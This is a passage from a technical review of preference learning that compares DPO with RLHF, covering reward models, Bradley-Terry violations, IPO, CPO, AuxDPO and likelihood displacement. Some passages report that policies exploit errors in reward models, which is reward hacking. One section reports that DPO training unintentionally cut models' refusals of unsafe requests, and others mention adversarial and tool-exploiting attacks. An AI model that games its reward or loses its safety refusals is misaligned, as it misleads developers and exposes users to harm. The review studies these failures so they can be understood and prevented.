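The reward model only has to recognize a good ending. The policy also has to learn that B is the better start by 0.94, and it needs such a value for every possible next token after every possible beginning. Together, these values form a Q-function. Deriving a policy from a Q-function takes one line of algebra, but working out the Q-function from the reward is the hard part of reinforcement learning. DPO has to learn the Q-function directly from comparisons.

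Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derived a difference in data requirements from this idea. In their example, an answer has two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect its reward. With n preference pairs, a reward model that looks for a rule with few features can reach a squared error of order

k log d / n

while DPO's error is at least of order d/n when n is large. The policy's target mixes the reward with the reference policy's probabilities, so it depends on all the features even when the reward depends on only a few. With 4,000 features of which 200 matter, k log d is about 1,660. If we ignore constants, the reward model then needs about 40% as many pairs as DPO. Five per cent is a realistic share, since Shi and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.2% to 7.5% for a real reward model.

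The proof assumes a fitting method that explicitly limits the number of features, which ordinary reward model training does not do. The paper also analyses a faster method, but its guarantee is too weak to establish an advantage at the sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. The paper's experiments are therefore more relevant to practice. The researchers trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset, starting from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2-large. As the data became scarcer, the separate reward model outperformed the other at judging both which answer was better and which was safer.

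### Tasks on which the advantage should disappear

If online training helps because judging is easier than writing, it shouldn't help on tasks where the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks.

The first task was to summarize a post in two words. Because the answer is so short, the policy hardly needs to plan ahead, and the value of each token is close to the reward. GPT-4o wrote the training summaries, chose the winner of each pair and judged the results on 6,000 posts. A round of online DPO raised the offline policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

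The second task kept summaries at full length but changed the reward to ROUGE-L, which counts words shared with the human summary in the same order. To score summaries this way, a model would need the human summary of every post, and if it had them, it could simply copy them. Online DPO did not improve the score. A second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

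The hypothesis predicts both results, but both are also easy to explain without it. The reward model received only the post and the summary, so it could not compute the overlap with a human summary it wasn't given, and training against an inaccurate reward model rarely helps under any theory. In the two-word task, the policy sampled with little randomness, so its 25 summaries of a post may have been nearly identical and given DPO little to learn from. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others. The hypothesis also predicts that the gap should close with unlimited preference data, which nobody can test directly. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points suggests that 93,000 pairs are far too few to close it.

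### Two ways to read a score from one network

Part of the evidence for the hypothesis is that global reward models rank answers better than DPO's implicit reward. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced this difference to another cause.

One study compared explicit and implicit reward models that started from the same language model and were trained on the same pairs with the same loss. The models differed only in how they computed the score. As a language model processes an answer, it builds a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that captures much of the answer's meaning. An explicit reward model computes the score by multiplying the representation of the complete answer by one list of weights. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that the network assigns to the answer's tokens, which requires a separate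 list of weights for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose, for example, that answers are one word long, the network's hidden representations are frozen, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". Training the implicit reward changes only the weights for those two tokens. The weights for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change, so their rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long the model trains. An explicit reward model applies the same weights to every answer, so if the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", training on "Yes" also raises the reward of "Sure".

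With longer answers, the implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing at identifying the better answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely at some point in an answer makes "Sure" less likely there. An update that raises the reward of a good answer can therefore lower the reward of a paraphrase of it.

Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed, labelled as rejected. Both kinds of reward model, trained from four small language models, ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2% of the time, far below chance.

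The effect was smaller but still clear on real preference data. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on either UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons between general chat answers, or RewardMATH, which contains right and wrong solutions to math problems.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
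| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

An explicit reward model is thus better on only some kinds of unfamiliar data. It did better when familiar content came in new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on mathematics and programming. New wording matters more for RLHF, because a policy in training mostly writes new answers to the kinds of prompts that the reward model was trained on. The explicit models also put a wider margin between good and bad answers, which earlier work by some of the same researchers linked to faster reinforcement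 learning.

*RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on a broader range of preferences, and its results also favor an explicit reward model. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.0% for an explicit reward model of the same size from the Llama 3.1 family. The two models were trained on different data, however, so the use of an implicit or explicit reward may account for only part of the difference.

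### Can a policy judge what it can't write?

Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit rewards do badly because the model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. This problem has an extreme generation-verification gap, because finding such a route can be very hard but checking one is easy. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When the same model was used to generate routes, none were valid.

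A policy can rank answers perfectly and still rarely write a correct one, because its implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy, rather than the probability itself. Raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β) is enough to rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ. If the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts and δ/β is 10, the trained policy can achieve this ranking while writing a correct answer only about once in 45 million attempts.

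The researchers tested two other explanations for the gap in accuracy between explicit and implicit reward models. The first was that an implicit reward depends on the hidden representations of unfinished answers, which might be misleading, so they trained explicit models on those representations. The second was that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, so they trained implicit models without a reference policy. Neither change accounted for the gap.

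These results weaken the support for the hypothesis of Swamy and colleagues, who took the implicit reward's lower accuracy as a sign that it has to learn something more complicated. Razin and colleagues leave open whether a generation-verification gap explains why RLHF produces better policies, which is separate from how well a policy ranks answers.

The Hamiltonian experiment strengthens the case for training on fresh answers in one respect, because it shows that a policy's accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to what it will write. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this in ordinary dialogue. As DPO moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model further from its reference policy, the model's accuracy on held-out human preferences kept rising, but its win rate against the reference policy peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a reward model, reward and win rate rose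 together over the range they tested. However, DPO had the higher win rate while both policies were close to the reference policy.

### A reward model without PPO

The best reply to the case for RLHF is that the case supports reward models and fresh samples, but not PPO. The gains that Swamy and colleagues measured came from supervised updates with the DPO loss, on new pairs that their reward model had labelled. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that DPO did much better in earlier studies when developers collected new pairs from the updated model in each round. *DDO-RM* (2026) points out that reasons for learning a reward model first don't determine how the policy should use it. Its method directly adjusts the probabilities of a finite set of candidate answers instead of using a noisy policy gradient.

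He and colleagues trained policies on Anthropic's dialogue data with online versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO and with four reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, and every method used a reward model to label or score fresh answers. The two groups of methods obtained nearly the same reward at a given distance from the reference policy. As the policies in both groups moved further away, their implicit rewards came to disagree with held-out human preferences more often than they agreed, which suggests that both groups were exploiting errors in the reward model.

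Online DPO loses part of DPO's appeal because the developer again has to train a reward model and generate answers, two of the main burdens of RLHF. But it needs no value model, and the developer can generate a whole round of answers at once instead of stopping to sample after every few updates.

The separate reward model may also be unnecessary. Ultra-DPO, proposed by He and colleagues, trains on human preference pairs with the DPO loss while applying a policy gradient to fresh answers, which it scores with the policy's own implicit reward. On the dialogue data, GPT-5.2 preferred Ultra-DPO's answers to the SFT model's 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for offline DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO.

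The implicit reward adds no outside information, and at the settings that worked best, the extra term mainly pushes the policy further in the direction it has already moved. Lowering β in ordinary DPO doesn't seem to have the same effect. The researchers tuned the KL penalty for each method, and Ultra-DPO kept improving at KL distances where DPO's win rate was already falling. Ultra-DPO's win rate also fell when there was almost no penalty on the new answers. The researchers acknowledge, citing Razin and colleagues, that the implicit reward may respond to superficial features, which would make its labels for new answers less reliable.

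Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, also blame the implicit reward for some of DPO's faults, but they propose a different offline loss rather than reinforcement learning. They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO-type losses can't improve a policy on prompts where it is poor without making it worse on prompts where it already matches people's preferences. For example, if people prefer response B to response A 73% of the time and the reference policy already writes B 73% of the time, DPO with β at 1 multiplies the odds of B by another 2.7, which raises B's share to 88%. The RLHF objective has the same optimum here, so an exact reward model and a perfect optimizer would also move B to 88%. In the paper's experiments, the new loss avoided this problem in a controlled test and had higher win rates than DPO-type losses on real preference data.

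## When direct preference optimization and RLHF have the same solution

DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective, so some criticisms of DPO also apply to RLHF. The derivation of DPO assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy can take any form. In practice, DPO also needs enough data to estimate the preferences. Researchers have studied what happens when each of these assumptions fails, and one group argues that the derivation also relies on an unstated assumption about the reference policy.

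DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their result holds whatever people's preferences are, as long as some reward function minimizes the reward model's loss. The DPO loss is the reward model's loss written in terms of the policy, so a policy that minimizes the DPO loss corresponds to a reward function that minimizes the reward model's loss.

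### Preferences that no score can fit

Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 73% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the Bradley-Terry model can't represent these preferences. In that model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards, and 73% corresponds to log-odds of 1. A's reward must be 1 above B's, and B's must be 1 above C's. A's reward is then 2 above C's, so people would prefer A to C 88% of the time rather than 73%.

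Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a measure of how badly the model fits. Let f(A, B) be the log-odds that people prefer A to B, and add up the log-odds around the triangle:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A)

If every term is a difference between two scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. In the example, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If people instead preferred C to A 73% of the time, their preferences would form a cycle and the sum would be 3. The triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random prompts and random sets of three answers. It is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

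The triangle-curl is a property of the preferences, so a larger language model can't remove it. DPO compares answers by subtracting one implicit reward from another, so its predicted log-odds always cancel around a triangle, whatever the model's size. Wills and colleagues proved that the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest possible loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first measures the network's error in approximating the best available scores, which shrinks as the network grows. The second is 1/24 of the triangle-curl, which stays the same. They also proved a lower bound on the gap when preferences and predictions stay away from 0% and 100%, so some excess loss is unavoidable under that condition.

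The excess loss can be small. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit to the first example predicts preferences of 66%, 66% and 80%. Its average loss is 0.593, compared with the ideal 0.582, and its scores still rank every pair correctly. For the cycle, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. The loss is then 0.693, which is ten times as far above the ideal as in the first example. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from data to future work, so it is unclear which example real preferences resemble more.

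*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons to expect some violation of the Bradley-Terry model. People may judge different pairs by different qualities, which can produce cycles, and raters may disagree with one another. Pooling raters' choices can break the model even if each rater follows it. Suppose all raters put A 4 points above C, but half think B is as good as A and half think it is as bad as C. Together they prefer A to B 74% of the time, B to C 74% and A to C 98%. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two figures imply 89% for the third.

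A Bradley-Terry reward model also subtracts scores, so RLHF has the same limit. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proved that fitting such a model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. If the data for the cycle hardly ever compare C with A, the fitted scores put A 2 points above C. The model then predicts that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, when they actually prefer C 73% of the time.

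Pukdee and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry model holds if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, as the demonstrations and samples in SPIN do. But even a perfect fit doesn't mean the scores measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that a habitual preference for concise answers or familiar formats can fit Bradley-Terry exactly, even if people would choose differently after careful thought.

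One remedy is a richer model of preferences. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits the log-odds of a preference into a difference between scores and a cyclic part. This can improve predictions, but a developer still needs a rule for choosing answers when preferences form a cycle, such as using the Nash equilibrium that SPPO is designed to find.

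### A policy that cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail when people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. The derivation assumes that the probability of every answer can be adjusted freely. But a language model has billions of parameters and far more possible answers, so changing the weights to make one answer more probable also changes the probability of others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) worked out the consequences in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

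They represent each reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every combination of prompt and answer. The implicit rewards that the policy can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the model has parameters. If the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest point, using a distance that gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often. The same preferences can therefore produce different policies, depending on which comparisons the developer collected.

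Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO fails. It has three answers, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with one parameter, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0. Raising θ moves probability from the second answer, which is the best, to the first. The implicit reward of the first answer exceeds that of the third by βθ, and the true difference is 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes βθ about 1, which takes probability away from the best answer. The table shows the calculation for β = 1.

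| Training | θ | Probability of the best answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between the first and third answers | 1.0 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three comparisons | −0.4 | 48% | 1.17 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons between the first and second answers | −0.5 | 51% | 1.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | −1.0 | 66% | 1.42 |

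RLHF with an accurate reward model can't produce a policy with a lower average reward than the reference policy. The optimizer can always keep the reference policy, which has no KL penalty, so it moves away only if the average reward rises by more than the penalty.

However, RLHF's reward model in this comparison can assign three separate rewards, while DPO has only one parameter. A reward model restricted to the same one-parameter family would make the same mistake as DPO, and so would the policy trained on it, in line with Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem. The example identifies a real weakness of DPO, but how much RLHF gains in practice depends on how much better its reward model fits the preferences.

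Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. Unrestricted, these numbers could fit the preferences without any change in the policy, so a penalty limits them to changes in reward that wouldn't affect RLHF's optimal policy, at least close to the reference policy. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the first two answers is such a change, because θ can only favor one of these answers over the other. With 1.5 added to both, setting θ to −0.5 reproduces all three true rewards, whatever the mix of comparisons. The method approximates RLHF well only when β is large. At β = 1, it moves the policy about half as far as RLHF does.

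After training with AuxDPO on UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model correctly answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test. The score was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 31.7% after IPO. The gain is large, but these tests did not include RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO recovers RLHF's solution in a real language model. AuxDPO's extra numbers might also help by absorbing errors from mislabeled pairs.

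Limited networks raise a further problem, which also affects reward models. Mohri and Zhong (2026) proved in *Mind the Gap* that if a network must give some pairs of answers nearly equal scores, no standard loss has a useful general guarantee that lowering it will reduce ranking errors. Their proof uses a single pair of near-synonymous answers. A model that scores them equally has almost the lowest loss the network can reach, but the pair counts as ranked wrongly under the proof's rule for ties. Few users would notice such an error, so the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training fails. Mohri and Zhong propose a margin that grows with the difference in meaning between the two answers.

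### A reference policy that favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough. They start from a consequence of the formula for the optimal policy. For any pair of answers,

log( π*(chosen) / π*(rejected) ) = log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) + reward difference / β

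Suppose the reward difference is 1, β is 0.5 and the reference policy's log-ratio is −3, which means the reference policy is about 20 times as likely to write the rejected answer as the chosen one. The optimal log-ratio is −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so the optimal policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected answer.

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF if and only if the optimal policy favours the chosen answer in every pair. They argue that when this condition fails, DPO only improves on the reference policy and may converge to a policy that still favours rejected answers.

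This claim doesn't follow from the algebra. The formula above, which DPO uses to express a reward difference, holds whether the optimal log-ratio is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues concede this in an appendix. They also acknowledge that RLHF would stop at −1 in such a case, because that is the best trade-off between the reward and the KL penalty.

Their proof that the condition is necessary assumes that the same answer wins every comparison. They take the RLHF optimum, shift some probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one, and show that the DPO loss falls. But under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 1 means that the lower-reward answer still wins 27% of the time, and those comparisons add to the loss as the policy shifts away from that answer. In the example, the average loss over both outcomes is 0.582 at a log-ratio of −1 and rises to 0.665 at +1. The RLHF optimum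 therefore also minimizes the DPO loss.

If the labels never varied, the loss would instead fall from 0.313 to 0.127. But it would also fall if the reference policy already favoured the chosen answer, so the same argument would show that DPO and RLHF differ even when Yang and colleagues' condition holds. That contradicts the other half of their theorem. The proof actually describes the effect of preferences that look certain, which doesn't depend on which answer the reference policy favours.

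A policy that still favours the rejected answer is therefore a result of the objective that DPO shares with RLHF. A developer who wants to avoid this can lower β. In the example, β = 0.25 gives an optimal log-ratio of −3 + 4 = 1, which favours the chosen answer. Favouring the rejected answer is not always harmful, since a language model may rarely write either answer.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, so the reward difference itself was 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means people would prefer the higher-reward response only 50.5% of the time. People's preferences are usually clearer than that, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The reference log-ratios, by contrast, had a standard deviation of about 47, which may reflect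 differences in length more than quality.

A more convincing practical concern is that DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the policy improves on the reference policy. If the reference log-ratio is −47 and β is 0.1, the weight falls below 1% before the policy gives the two answers equal probability. Training could therefore leave many such pairs in the wrong order.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for favouring the chosen answers to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is

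−log σ( difference in implicit rewards − γ ( 1/π_ref(chosen) + 1/π_ref(rejected) ) )

where γ sets the strength of the constraint. The subtracted term is a margin that the difference in implicit rewards has to overcome. In the example, any margin above 0.5 makes the optimal policy favour the chosen answer. CPO thus deliberately departs from the RLHF solution instead of restoring the equivalence.

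The formula is hard to apply literally to whole answers. If an answer has a log-probability of −40, 1/π_ref is about 2 × 10^17, so the margin would be enormous at γ = 0.25, the value used in the main experiments. Every gradient weight would then stay at 1, which would remove the mechanism that keeps DPO from suppressing rejected answers without limit. A working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, for instance by averaging over tokens.

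In the main experiment, CPO had a small lead over DPO, with a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% against 25.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 32.6% against 28.9% on Arena-Hard. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO then won 15% to 17% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, and CPO won 24% to 28%. This is good evidence, independent of the theorem, that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor.

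### Preferences that look certain

The remaining assumption is that the data give a good estimate of how often people prefer each answer. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time and the dataset contains three comparisons of the pair, there is a 51% chance that this answer wins all three, which makes the observed preference 100%. With only one comparison per pair, the observed preference for the winning answer is always 100%.

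The Bradley-Terry model can match a preference of 100% only with an infinite difference in reward, so the loss has no minimum and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' equivalence result no longer applies. DPO's loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore loses its effect in the cases where the data least justify confidence.

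RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the reward model's loss also falls as the difference in scores grows. In practice, developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the data, so its scores stay finite. The developer can therefore still use β to control how far the policy moves from the reference policy. If the difference in scores stops at 5, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two answers by 148 when β is 1, but by only 1.6 when β is 10. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes removing the reward model as losing an important source of regularization. Developers can partly replace that regularization by stopping DPO early.

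Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a more systematic solution, identity preference optimization (IPO). They noted that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO maximizes the win rate itself, minus the KL penalty. Because a win rate can't exceed 100%, the penalty always has some influence.

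Suppose there are two answers, people always prefer the first, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. The first answer beats an answer drawn from the reference policy 75% of the time, and the second does so 25% of the time, if comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win. IPO's optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 62% when β is 1 and 51% when β is 10. DPO gives it a probability of 100% for both values of β.

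As with DPO, the developer can train on preference pairs without a reward model. If h is the log-ratio of the chosen to the rejected answer under the policy, minus the same log-ratio under the reference policy, the loss is

( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the policy should multiply the reference policy's odds in favor of the preferred answer by 148. The squared loss penalizes overshooting this target as well as falling short of it. If people disagree about which answer is better, their targets have opposite signs. When two answers are compared many times and one is preferred 80% of the time, h settles at 3 instead of 5.

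Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a set of three answers, where each pair was compared once and one answer beat the other two. DPO moved all the probability to the winner at every value of β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when β was larger. They did not test language models. IPO performed about as well as DPO in a later comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

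IPO doesn't correct a poor reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target is the reference policy's log-ratio plus a fixed margin. In the example with a reference log-ratio of −3 and a β of 0.5, the target is −2, which favours the rejected answer even more than the RLHF optimum does.

The result also depends on which answers the developer samples for comparison. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows this with an explicit formula for IPO's solution. When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, people may prefer answer A to answer B even though B beats weak answers more reliably than A does. Adding enough weak answers to the comparisons would then make IPO favour B.

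### Which failures RLHF shares

The table uses "RLHF" to mean a Bradley-Terry reward model followed by exact optimization of the policy, except where it mentions practice.

| Assumption | What happens when it fails | Does RLHF share the failure? | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences follow Bradley-Terry | No set of scores fits, and the ranking can depend on which pairs people compare | Yes | Models that allow cycles, or methods based on win rates, such as SPPO and IPO |
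| The policy can express the true reward | The best answer can lose probability, even with unlimited data | Only if the reward model is similarly limited | AuxDPO, or a separate reward model |
| The reference policy doesn't favour the rejected answer too strongly | The optimal policy may still favour the rejected answer, but the equivalence holds | Yes | A lower β, a better reference policy or CPO |
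| The observed preferences are not certain | Implicit rewards grow without limit and the KL penalty loses its effect | In principle, but underfitting of the reward model limits it in practice | IPO, or stopping early |

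## When training lowers the probability of the preferred answer

The worked example of the DPO loss showed that training can widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely. Several groups had already noticed this when Razin, Malladi and colleagues named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and studied where the lost probability goes. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers during training while the loss decreases.

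They call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For example, it is harmless for a model to start writing "yes" when the preferred answer is "Yes", but not to start writing "Yes" when the preferred answer is "No".

### One prompt and one token

Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained the model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and after its largest drop.

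| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Before | After | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
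| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. The largest drop, in Llama-3-8B, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The harmful drops occurred when the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

Displacement occurred here with one example and one token, and also without SFT and with IPO in place of DPO, although earlier researchers had blamed it on too little model capacity, the SFT stage, or interference between different examples or tokens.

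### Why similar answers fall together

A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its hidden representation of the text so far by that token's list of weights, number by number, and adding up the results (an inner product). Higher scores mean higher probabilities. DPO moves the hidden representation towards the preferred token's list and away from the rejected one's. If the lists are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little in common with the preferred token's list.

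Suppose each list has two numbers, one for how negative a word is and one for how emphatic. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, −1), so training makes the representation less emphatic but also less negative. A step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, that of "Never" by −1.75 and that of "Yes" by +0.5. If their probabilities were 80%, 10% and 10%, they become about 73%, 3% and 25%. The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 8 to 28, which is the goal of DPO, but "No" becomes less likely because "Yes" gains probability. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which raises the score of "No", so the outcome in a real model depends on which effect is larger.

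In the example, "No" loses because its inner product with "Never" (1.5) is larger than its inner product with itself (1). Razin and colleagues derived a similar comparison for longer answers, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = ⟨H_chosen, H_rejected⟩ − ‖H_chosen‖²

H is the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of an answer, ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, and ‖H‖² is the inner product of H with itself. The higher the score, the more the preferred answer's probability should fall. The derivation assumes that training can adjust every hidden representation freely, and the score weights all positions equally, so its predictions needed testing on real models.

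For each of three models, the researchers ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the preferred answers always lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and they gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Earlier work had proposed predicting displacement by counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but this count did not predict it, and neither did comparing only the final hidden representations. However, the CHES score partly measures length, because nearly all these inner products are positive and a long rejected answer adds more of them. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-corrected version to filter data.

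Other studies support the link between this drop in probability and the similarity of the two answers. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can lower the preferred answer's probability when the answers are similar. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step in favour of one answer also made its paraphrases more likely. Presumably, lowering the probability of a rejected answer can likewise lower that of a similar preferred answer.

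### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can undo safety training. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same kind.

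DPO on these pairs lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals of new requests fell by similar amounts. Models often become less safe when they are trained to be more helpful, but here the only aim was to make them refuse.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" and "Never", and the probability moved to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs in which both answers complied, also reduced refusals. Much of the failure therefore came from how the researchers built the pairs. But they followed the usual DPO recipe of labelling a model's own answers, and any developer improving a model that already behaves fairly well will get many similar pairs.

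They compared two remedies. The older one adds an SFT term to the loss:

DPO loss − λ log π(chosen)

where λ sets how strongly the term pushes up the preferred answer. SLiC-HF, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey as a contemporary of DPO, already combined such a term with a loss on the margin between the answers. A related method from 2024, DPOP, adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference policy. The other remedy is to discard the pairs with high CHES scores and run ordinary DPO on the rest.

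Both remedies prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. This is probably because the SFT term makes particular refusals more likely while the similar pairs continue to push the model away from refusals in general. Filtering removes that push. It also left mostly pairs that set a refusal against an answer that complied, which make the desired behavior much clearer. The researchers kept only 5% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals began to fall again when they kept more.

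DPO doesn't always weaken refusals. Razin and colleagues avoided displacement without a filter by training on human-labeled answers from many different models. In *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025), DPO cut the success rate of adversarial requests from 59.7% to 3.0%. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) followed OLMo-32B through training and found that it refused sensitive cultural questions more often after DPO than after SFT. Results were weaker in *MCP Safety Training* (2025), which covers harmless-looking attacks that exploit the tools connected to a model. Before DPO, no model refused more than 25% of these attacks by a strict measure. After training on 4,410 pairs, the best model refused about a third.

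### Rejected answers the model would never write

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* describes another cause of displacement, the squeezing effect, which arises when the rejected answer is already very unlikely. Suppose four tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes D down. The gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so A's score rises most. After one large step, A has 68%, B 25%, C 6% and D 0.2%. C loses a third of its probability even though it wasn't the rejected token. If each answer were a single token, the upward push on the preferred token would offset this loss. In longer answers, the preferred and rejected tokens usually follow different text, so the upward push applies in a different context from the squeezing and doesn't offset it.

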